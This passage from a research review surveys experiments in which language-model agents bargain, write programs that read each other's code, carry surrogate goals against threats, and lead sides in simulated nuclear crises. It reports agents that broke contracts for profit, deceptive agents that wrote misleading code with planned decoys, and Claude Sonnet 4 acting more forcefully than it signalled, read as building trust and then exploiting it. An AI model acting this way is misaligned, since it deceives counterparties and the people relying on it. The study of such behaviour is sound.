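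This result is encouraging but limited. The simulation included only six existing models, so it could not produce a new one built to exploit a mediator or a badly drafted contract. The researchers also guaranteed that the mediator would follow its rule and that players would make the payments they owed. In a real dispute, finding someone who can guarantee this may be the main difficulty. The games mostly test whether players can reach an outcome that they all prefer to mutual defection. They are a weaker test of disputes like Chicken, in which each side wants a different agreement. Even so, contracts produced unequal results. With equal shares of all models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 under contracts, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation alone would have given it.

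### A contract that one side can reopen

A contract protects a party only if the other side cannot escape it. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests this with what economists call the hold-up problem. A seller can spend 8 to adapt a machine for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. Nobody else wants the machine. After the seller has adapted it, the buyer can offer a price of 1, and the seller does better accepting that than getting nothing. A seller who foresees this does not adapt the machine, and the buyer gets the ordinary version for almost nothing. Both would be better off with the adapted machine at any price between about 8 and 12, but the buyer cannot commit to paying such a price. The same inability to commit led to war in the example of shifting power.

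One solution is an option that gives the buyer the right to buy at 15 and rules out a sale at any other price. The buyer will use it only if the seller has adapted the machine, so adapting earns the seller 15 − 8 = 7. If the option is renegotiable, the buyer can ignore it and offer 1, and the seller is no safer than before. But in a laboratory experiment by the economists Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), sellers invested much more often with a renegotiable option than with no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggested that the price in the contract affects what people feel entitled to, even when the price isn't binding.

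Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play under the same terms. The table shows how often both sides took part and the seller adapted the machine.

| Terms | People | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Renegotiable option | 67.2% | 0% |
| Binding option | 90.9% | 100% |

The prompts told both models to maximize profit and said that the deal was a one-off. Removing either statement made no difference, and neither did describing the deal in plain business language. Across all these variants, only 2 of the 5,194 sellers who reached the decision without a binding option adapted the machine. In a separate test, the researchers offered 768 sellers either a token price or half the cost of a completed adaptation. All of them accepted, whereas a person might have refused out of a sense of entitlement to the contract price.

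The models responded to the payoffs and were not just following a rule that options protect investment. When the researchers changed the numbers so that adapting would lower the seller's profit, 184 of 185 sellers did not adapt. In another variant, the seller named the price. Every seller then adapted without a contract, but none did under the renegotiable option, which was meant to encourage the investment. The option let the buyer insist on paying only 15 for the adapted machine, which would leave the seller with 7, while the seller could charge about 10 for the ordinary one.

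The human results come from a separate experiment, so their rates are not strictly comparable with the models'. The models could also exchange only one price offer, without discussion. The contrast between the two options is still clear, because it appeared in every pairing and variant. People's sense of fairness can partly make up for a weak contract, but these models invested only when the contract's terms made it profitable. Yao and colleagues also mention an experiment in which models wrote supply contracts in ordinary language and sometimes broke them for extra profit.

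### Bargaining with private information

In the hold-up game, the buyer could see whether the seller had adapted the machine. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, instead studied a game in which a buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knows the demand for the product. They compared 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with the game's known equilibrium, in which each side acts in its own interest and revises its beliefs based on the other's offers.

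The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and, before losses from delay, captured 95.4% of the available gains. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the gains, depending on how much the researchers reduced them each round. The equilibrium already includes the delay that rational parties would cause by concealing or testing private information, so most of the delay had other causes. The loss came from slow bargaining, as in a strike that ends in a settlement both sides could have reached sooner.

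Stronger models captured more of the gains and made fewer serious mistakes. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. How the two sides split the gains depended more on the developer than on the model's strength. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer received 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Most of these models would probably reach an agreement, but the amount their owners gained from it could differ widely.

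How patient the prompts told the agents to be had the greatest influence on the division, accounting for 90% of the explained variation. An owner who loses a lot from delay can therefore tell an agent to bargain as if delay mattered little. This is similar to the company that appoints a manager to defend its market whatever the losses, and it works in a similar way because each side in these games knew how patient the other had been told to be. If both owners did this, they might bargain for longer and lose more of what they were dividing.

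### Stakes, memory and reputation

The models had nothing to gain or lose in these games, because the payoffs were numbers in a prompt, usually with an instruction to maximize them. In commerce, the agent's owner has the real stakes, and an agent that reliably follows instructions may serve the owner's interests without having any of its own. Liang and Xu describe a trial in which Claude agents traded real belongings for Anthropic employees, and the more capable agents got better prices. This suggests that bargaining skill carries over to real goods, but it doesn't show that an agent would keep a promise once doing so meant a very large loss for its owner.

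The models may also have recognized the games. The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives appear in many textbooks, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this may partly explain why models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shi and colleagues warn against using the rates from their ten-round games to estimate deception by deployed systems. Comparisons that change a single rule, such as whether an option is binding or renegotiable, are more informative because they don't depend on knowing how often models invest in general. These games also leave out other ways to make intentions credible, such as submitting code in place of actions or sending costly signals in a crisis.

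The researchers gave the agents in these experiments only short memories. Agents in the ten-round games carried forward only trust scores and brief comments, while those in *CoopEval* normally saw the last three rounds. Longer memory may not help, since models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with changing partners cooperated less when they saw more of their partners' past.

Kokotajlo suspected that reputation might restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. The *CoopEval* results give some reason for that concern. When partners changed every round, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, so an agent had little reason to build a good record. Deployed agents may have more to protect, since they can deal with the same customers for years and their owners can lose business or face lawsuits. But the undoing problem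 applies to reputations too, since an owner can replace the model behind an agent's name.

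## Tests of readable code and surrogate goals in language models

Program games and surrogate goals both began as theory, but researchers have now built simple versions of both with language models. Program games depend on how an agent responds to the text of the other side's program, and surrogate goals depend on how an agent responds to an unusual kind of threat.

### Predicting what a program will do

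A player can use its opponent's code only if it understands that code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 programs that people had written to play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. The programs averaged 76 lines. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the right answers.

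They also removed the comments and class names, which might identify a famous strategy. In a harder version, they replaced every name in the code with a random string. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 84% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning in writing | 86% | 88% | 82% |
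| GPT-4.1, reasoning in writing | 85% | 85% | 84% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning in writing | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40% | 47% | 42% |

The best models evidently followed the logic of the code rather than just recognising names. They made more mistakes with programs that choose partly at random.

An accuracy of 88% could be enough to support cooperation. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose a player in a single round cooperates only when it predicts that its opponent will, and its predictions are right 88% of the time for both cooperators and defectors. The opponent then averages 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 by cooperating and 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 5 = 1.48 by defecting. Cooperating is better for the opponent as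 long as the predictions are right more than 5/7 of the time, or about 71%.

Nobody wrote the SPARC programs to fool a reader, whereas an opponent with something to gain would look for code that the reader misjudges. Accuracy on such code could be far lower. The models also only had to predict how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, which is easier than predicting how it treats a program that is reading it in turn. Newer models would probably score higher, but they would probably also write more misleading code.

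### Programs that agents rewrite

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on Kimi-K2, an open model, write the programs. In each of ten rounds, two agents each wrote a plan in words and turned it into a Python program. The two programs then played a match, during which each could read the other's current code. Before the next round, each agent saw the results and the program its opponent had just used. The researchers repeated the whole experiment ten times for each pairing.

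The programs played either a ten-move Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 by taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. Both players do well if each takes only its own colour, but each is tempted to take every coin.

The researchers told every agent to maximize its score, and varied the rest of the instruction. They told cooperative agents not to deceive or exploit the opponent, but let them defend themselves. They invited deceptive agents to mislead the opponent when this would help, and told self-interested agents only to be efficient and protect their scores.

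All three types of agent generally earned the most when they played against cooperative agents. The deceptive and self-interested agents took moderate advantage of them. Self-interested agents did best in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma the ranking depended on which agents were paired. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried most often to exploit a weakness, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. This suggests the agents seldom disguised their code unless told to. However, GPT-4o also read the agents' private plans, and the deceptive agents had instructions to describe any deception there, so their deception was easier to detect.

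One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent chose moves by a simple fixed rule. It planned a program that would use this rule to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move, then pick the best move. To disguise this, it planned to copy some of the opponent's functions so that the code would look familiar, and to add a decoy function that never chose a move and a comment describing the program as a slight improvement on the simple rule. The finished program contained the prediction method and the copied functions but not the decoy or the comment, and a careful reader could have worked out what it did.

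Programs become harder to read as they grow. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a rock-paper-scissors program, written by a language model, that combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent and estimates what the opponent expects it to do. The program's comments make it easy to follow, but a rival with something to hide would not supply accurate ones.

### Why the programs stopped reading each other

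The programs used their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In later rounds, the agents instead read the opponent's previous program themselves between matches and built their response into their next program. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of these later programs as having no clear connection to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on short programs similar to tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's moves and ignore its code.

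This makes sense because the agents were language models that could interpret code, which is the ability SPARC measures, but the programs that played for them had no model to consult during a match. The programs had to rely on cruder methods, such as searching the opponent's code for particular words.

It also means the experiment is weak evidence about program equilibrium. Unlike Tennenholtz's program, tit for tat needs repeated moves, and it works just as well when nobody can see the code. To find out how much the open code contributed, researchers would have to compare these agents with agents that could not read each other's code. *RevengeBench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in competitive games, giving a model no code, code reconstructed from the opponent's behaviour, or the opponent's actual code. Duclaux and colleagues found more cooperation when programs knew more about each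 other, but their programs followed fixed logical rules.

The agents also never had to decide whether to believe the code they saw, because the researchers' software ran both programs and gave each one the other's actual code. Real rivals would need someone to guarantee that the code they are shown is the code that runs.

### Which instructions would spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate selection in a population that began with equal numbers of the three types. In the Coin Game, the self-interested agents took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix. They suggest that cooperation survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is effective and easy to write, whereas the Coin Game requires spatial planning.

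The researchers call the stable populations approximate program equilibria. In a true program equilibrium, no other program would do better, but the simulation compared only three instructions, all given to a single model. "Deceptive" refers to an agent's instructions, and an agent with those instructions may still write a program that usually cooperates.

### Cooperating with similar code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, whereas Tennenholtz's program requires an exact copy. In each of ten runs, two agents wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played 20 moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After both had cooperated, a program cooperated again on the next move in 305 of 306 cases.

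Similarity may not explain this result. The prompt also suggested cooperating at first and using a strategy such as tit for tat whenever the comparison was unclear. Two programs that did this would cooperate throughout without comparing anything. One suggested way to compare programs was to count how often the words "cooperate" and "defect" appear in the opponent's code. An opponent could defeat this test by adding words that have no effect on its moves.

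A model could also rely on a similarity score from someone else or judge similarity itself. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a score for how similar their partner was and found large differences in how they used it, though some responded consistently across games and wordings. The choice of data behind the score made little or no difference, so a model might cooperate because its partner gives similar answers to questions unrelated to cooperation. When models instead read another model's reasoning and judged similarity themselves, they systematically rated it as very similar to their own. An agent that does this with nearly every partner cannot use similarity to protect itself from defectors.

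### Models as interpreters

Lin and colleagues rely on the model itself to interpret the other side's code. In their method, one agent's program stays fixed while o4-mini reads it and writes the best reply it can. The model then revises its program several times, using any error messages and the results of trial games. Then the agents switch roles. At the end, the method selects the pair of programs with the highest combined score.

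They tested it on three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In the hardest, each player gets 11 if both choose their first option, but each loses 30 if one chooses its first option and the other its second. The programs reached the best outcome immediately in two of the games and after one revision in the third. The method was much less reliable in a grid world where two agents must pick up each piece of food together. Individual trials came close to the best possible score, but the average varied widely and fell in the later stages.

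The players had identical interests, so neither had any reason to mislead or exploit the other. Lin and colleagues justify the open exchange of code partly by this lack of incentive to deceive. The method would not produce cooperation in a one-move Prisoner's Dilemma, because the finished programs do not read each other. Reading a rival's code helps an agent adapt to the rival, but the code can work as a conditional commitment only if a program can still respond to the other program after both are final.

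### Teaching a model to care about burned money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reported the first experimental test of surrogate goals. The surrogate goal was to prevent a threatener from burning its own money. An agent that gives in to 40% of threats to spend $100 on harming its owner should also give in to 40% of threats to burn $100. If the agent refuses a threat to burn money, the threatener can carry it out without harming the owner.

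The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then checked them by hand and corrected most. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant in the harmful version, and to burn the same amount in the surrogate version. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas, which the agent should ignore. The agent could only give in or refuse, and the researchers collected 20 answers to each version to estimate how often it gave in.

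The researchers first had to change how the models responded to threats in general. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to add. Even strong models often gave in to harmless threats as readily as to harmful ones, which would have made the surrogate goal impossible to test. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore harmless threats and yield to sufficiently serious ones, and gave examples of both. The experiment tests whether a model can apply a given way of responding to a new kind of threat, and provides little evidence about whether it responds wisely.

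### Four ways to add the goal

The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat the burning of $1,000 exactly as it would treat $1,000 spent on harming its user. The prompt also gave examples of what did and did not count as a surrogate threat.

The second method was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on threats to burn money, paired with responses to the matching harmful threats. The researchers used 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. Training on GPT-3.5's own responses worked better than training on responses from GPT-4, although GPT-4 was the stronger model.

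The third method divided the task into three steps:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with a harmful threat that costs the threatener the same amount.
3. The model reads the rewritten scenario and decides whether to give in.

Each step is a separate request, so in the last step the model has no record of the first two. If it could see the original threat, it might refuse more often because it would know that nobody was really in danger. When the first step finds no threat to burn money, the model answers the original text. The fourth method is the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

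### How closely the responses matched

For each scenario, the researchers compared how often the agent gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified agent gave in to the harmful one. Their error measure is the average of

(*p*surrogate − *p*harmful)².

If the agent gives in to one threat 40% of the time and to the other 60%, the error is 0.2² = 0.04. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

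The measure needs a correction for chance. If an agent gives in to both threats exactly half the time, two samples of 20 answers will still usually differ. The average squared difference would be 0.025, which would look like an error of about 16 percentage points in the method. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this chance variation, which sometimes left a result slightly below zero.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match, and the three-step method was nearly as close, with or without the trained rewriter. The simple prompt did much worse. The three-step result for GPT-3.5 is unreliable, because the model refused to rewrite threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios were usable.

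A surrogate goal should also not change the rest of the agent's behaviour. For instance, it should not make the agent start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes in protest. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat, and measured how much each method changed the agent's choices.

| Method | Match between the two threats | Approximate change when there was no threat |
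|---|---|---|
| Prompt, answering at once | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Prompt, reasoning in writing | Poor | Slightly more than 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points |

The prompt also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, and it lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but it refused many more questions about its own views. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on test scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it matches the desired responses almost as well as fine-tuning and interferes less with the models' other behaviour.

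### Whether a threatener would switch

The error measure treats giving in too often and too rarely as equally bad, but they have different consequences. In the earlier example of a surrogate goal, the target gave in to the original threat three times out of four, which made that threat worth 1.25 to the threatener. The surrogate threat brings the threatener 5 if the target gives in and costs 9 to carry out. If the target gives in to it with probability *p*, it is worth

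5*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 9,

which is less than 1.25 if *p* is below about 73.2%. An agent that gives in to the surrogate threat just two percentage points less often than to the original one would give a well-informed threatener a reason to go back to the harmful threat. In the experiment both threats cost the same, so any shortfall would do so. If the agent instead gives in too often, the threatener will prefer the surrogate threat, but the owner will pay more often.

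As a remedy, Oesterheld and colleagues mention making the agent somewhat less willing to give in to harmful threats. This would leave more room for error, but it could hurt the owner if a threatener ignored the surrogate goal and made a harmful threat.

Matching the two responses would also be harder outside these scenarios. A business could answer hostile advertisements with its own, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. A harmful threat may also affect a third party whom the surrogate threat does not. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

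Such tests would need a threatener, which this experiment did not have, so it does not show whether a rival would believe that the agent cares about burned money. The three-step method has some advantage here, because a rival could read the short program that controls the steps, while the effects of fine-tuning are hidden in the network's weights. But the rival would still have to test how well the model detects and rewrites threats, and the owner could delete the program at any time.

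The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 two years earlier, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from the same period. Newer models would probably follow the simple prompt more accurately, so the advantage of the more elaborate methods may have shrunk.

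## Experiments on threats in simulated crises

Other researchers have studied how two sides respond to threats in simulated international crises, some with language models as the leaders and others with people as the targets. Schelling's theory implies that a threat works better the more firmly its target believes it. But more believable threats don't necessarily prevent conflict, because both sides can make them and a target may refuse to give in to a threat it believes.

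### A nuclear crisis between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender up to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne gave each one a number. A full conventional assault counted as 80, an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" as 125, a limited nuclear strike as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000.

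Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over. A signal could therefore influence the opponent only on later turns, through the reputation it helped to build. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. Twelve games also had a deadline, when the side with more territory won.

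### How often actions matched signals

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Matched | More forceful than signalled | Less forceful than signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |

This measure is lenient at the bottom of the scale and strict at the top. A model that signalled sweeping economic sanctions (30) and then sent in ground troops (70) would count as having matched its signal, but a model that signalled moving nuclear weapons forward (175) and then tested one (250) would not.

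Claude's honesty seemed to depend on the stakes. It matched its signals in 84% of its low-level actions but exceeded them in 70% of its mid-level and 60% of its high-level ones. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Part of the contrast could also come from the uneven scale or from grouping turns by the action taken. Turns in which a model goes further than it signalled will tend to fall in the higher groups.

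Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, much as Schelling might have advised. But the prompt for one of the two leaders called him unpredictable and said he decided by intuition "with bravado", so some of this reasoning may have come from the role it was assigned.

The game also gave the models private information. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into an action one to three steps more forceful, and only the model that had chosen it knew this was an accident. There were 46 such accidents. The prompts invited the models to consider revealing them, but no model revealed any. Staying silent may have been reasonable, since an aggressor could also call a deliberate attack an accident, and the opponent would have had little reason to believe either claim.

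### How opponents responded to threats

The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the turn after 77 of them (27%) and either escalated or stayed at the same level after the other 208. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the count of 208 combines opponents that escalated with those that stayed at the same level.

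Holding steady can also mean that a threat worked. In one game, Claude threatened Gemini with overwhelming retaliation if it launched nuclear weapons. If Gemini had kept up a conventional attack without launching them, it would have done what Claude demanded, but this would have counted as a failure. Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, which we would need to know to judge whether threats helped. The result is starker for the most forceful actions. Models chose a limited nuclear strike or something higher on the scale on 28 turns that weren't the last in their game, and the opponent de-escalated after only four of them.

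No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules offer a simpler explanation. Conceding meant losing territory, and territory decided the winner. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so, unlike in Fearon's model, no settlement was better for both sides than fighting on. The prompts also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies, or that hesitation would mean annihilation. A model that never concedes under these conditions might still accept a reasonable deal if offered one.

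GPT-5.2 changed the most between games. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, and the median of its most forceful actions was 175. With a deadline, it won six of eight and the median rose to 900. The games with deadlines also used different crises, so the deadlines may not be the whole cause. But a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

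The tournament attracted alarming headlines, partly because 95% of the games involved at least one use of tactical nuclear weapons. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model used them in at most 11% of its actions. The two figures are compatible because an average game involved about 31 choices, and if each had an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, 96% of games would include at least one. The critique also objects that accidents could only make actions more forceful. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose lesser actions that an accident escalated to all-out war.

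### Did credibility speed up escalation?

Payne also argues that the two sides escalated faster when each found the other credible. The evidence is the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Players | Credibility of each side | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claudes | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| Two GPT-5.2s | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Two Geminis | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

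These games don't support the claim. The pair with low credibility took a nuclear step first. One of the pairs with high credibility had the shortest game of the three, and the other played to the 40-turn limit without going further than announcing that nuclear weapons were being considered. The games also used different models and different crises, and only the Gemini models had a deadline.

Payne also argues that credibility hurt GPT-5.2 because opponents trusted it to show restraint. Across the tournament, opponents rated its resolve as highly credible 51% of the time, more often than they did for either other model. But in the open-ended games, which it lost, the figure was 43%, slightly below Claude's 46%. In the deadline games, most of which it won, the figure was 67%. The ratings therefore don't show that being credible invited attack. More likely, opponents exploited GPT-5.2 because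 they expected it to yield, like a driver in Chicken who always swerves.

The nuclear policy researchers Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide evidence about language models and not about human crises. Models learn from published writing on strategy, which covers coercion much more than ending a war or tolerating defeat, and from official statements in which governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Their training data probably also includes Schelling's work, so their fluent use of his ideas is weak support for his theory.

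### Asking for the same advice five times

A tournament of 21 games can't show how much of a model's behaviour is chance. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for one piece of advice per prompt and gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure.

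In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Recommendations to use nuclear force made up less than 2% of any model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

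The models often gave different answers to the same question.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

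A rival with a copy of DeepSeek could estimate how often it recommends a nuclear threat, but in many crises neither the rival nor the model's owner could predict its next recommendation. Gemini was the most consistent model, but not always the most restrained. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model did, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

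The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added pressure did. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of this may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. The rate rose significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences said that the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike.

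Restraint in a crisis didn't carry over to arms control either. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The available answers may have contributed to this, because they left out conditional commitments. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the arms-control questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

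These scenarios had no opponent, so the benchmark measures how readily models recommend threats, not whether the threats would work. It also has no human answers for comparison. The models recommended threatening force far more often than using it, but the benchmark can't show whether they were bluffing, because no scenario covered what to do after the other side had defied a threat.

### Reducing escalation with prompts and settings

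Some of this behaviour is easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, adapted an earlier wargame in which one model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, and ran the game ten times for each change they tested. More severe actions gave a country a higher score.

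| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Medium randomness (temperature 0.5) | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness (temperature 0.01) | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Asking the model to write down its own thoughts about de-escalation before acting evidently helped more than giving it general advice.

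Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model with ten runs per change, which is a narrow basis for that conclusion. Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely answer more common, which helps only if that answer is peaceful and not, for example, a nuclear threat.

Another limitation is that all eight countries received the same change, and the game did not measure whether they achieved their goals. A country that restrained itself while its rivals did not might have fared as badly as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's open-ended games. The experiment shows that developers can make a group of identical agents less aggressive, but it gives no evidence that one such agent could protect its owner's interests against a different opponent.

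### Threats that a machine would carry out

The experiments with people tested Schelling's reasoning more directly, by varying whether a human could still back out of a threat. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Everyone first read a vague version of the warning, then one or both of two explicit versions. In the explicit versions, Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO made such an attack. In the human-controlled version, Putin had given the order. In the automated version, an AI system would launch as soon as it detected the attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the threat was real.

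The first sample was 800 members of the public. Explicit threats had a large effect whether or not they were automated. The share who thought Russia would probably use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and the share willing to cross it fell from 54% to 45%. Automation made the effect larger. People who read about the automated system put the chance of a nuclear launch 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about Putin's order. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20% compared with 10.9%).

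The wording may have exaggerated the difference by stressing that a computer would make the final decision in one version and Putin in the other. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore removed those sentences for a second sample of about 1,060 people. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. The third sample was 117 Members of Parliament, who read both explicit versions.

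| Members of Parliament | Vague threat | Human-controlled nuclear threat | Automated nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automating the threat did not make it significantly more believable to the Members of Parliament, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. On the seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18.

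Threats also had drawbacks for the side that made them. In the public samples, explicit nuclear threats made people see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly increase these effects, perhaps because explicit threats had left little room for further change. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a threatener could gain at once, while the target's extra military spending would take years to have an effect. A leader thinking only about the present crisis might therefore find automation tempting. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

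The public also feared accidents. In the first sample, automation raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by just over 13 points, even if NATO respected the line. This weakens the logic of the threat, because a target gains from complying only to the extent that complying makes a launch less likely. Automation raised the perceived risk of crossing the line by slightly less, 12.3 points, so on average it did not increase the perceived safety benefit of complying. People still became more opposed to crossing. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident can itself persuade a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down would end the crisis and lead Russia to switch the system off, but the scenario included no such assurance.

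The experiment also left out much of the commitment problem. Respondents were told as fact that the system was on, whereas a real target would have to wonder whether Putin could still switch it off. Even the Soviet Perimeter system left the final launch decision to an officer in a bunker. The survey therefore estimates how people might respond to a commitment they accept as real, but does not show that a government could make such a commitment.

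### Belief, compliance and stability

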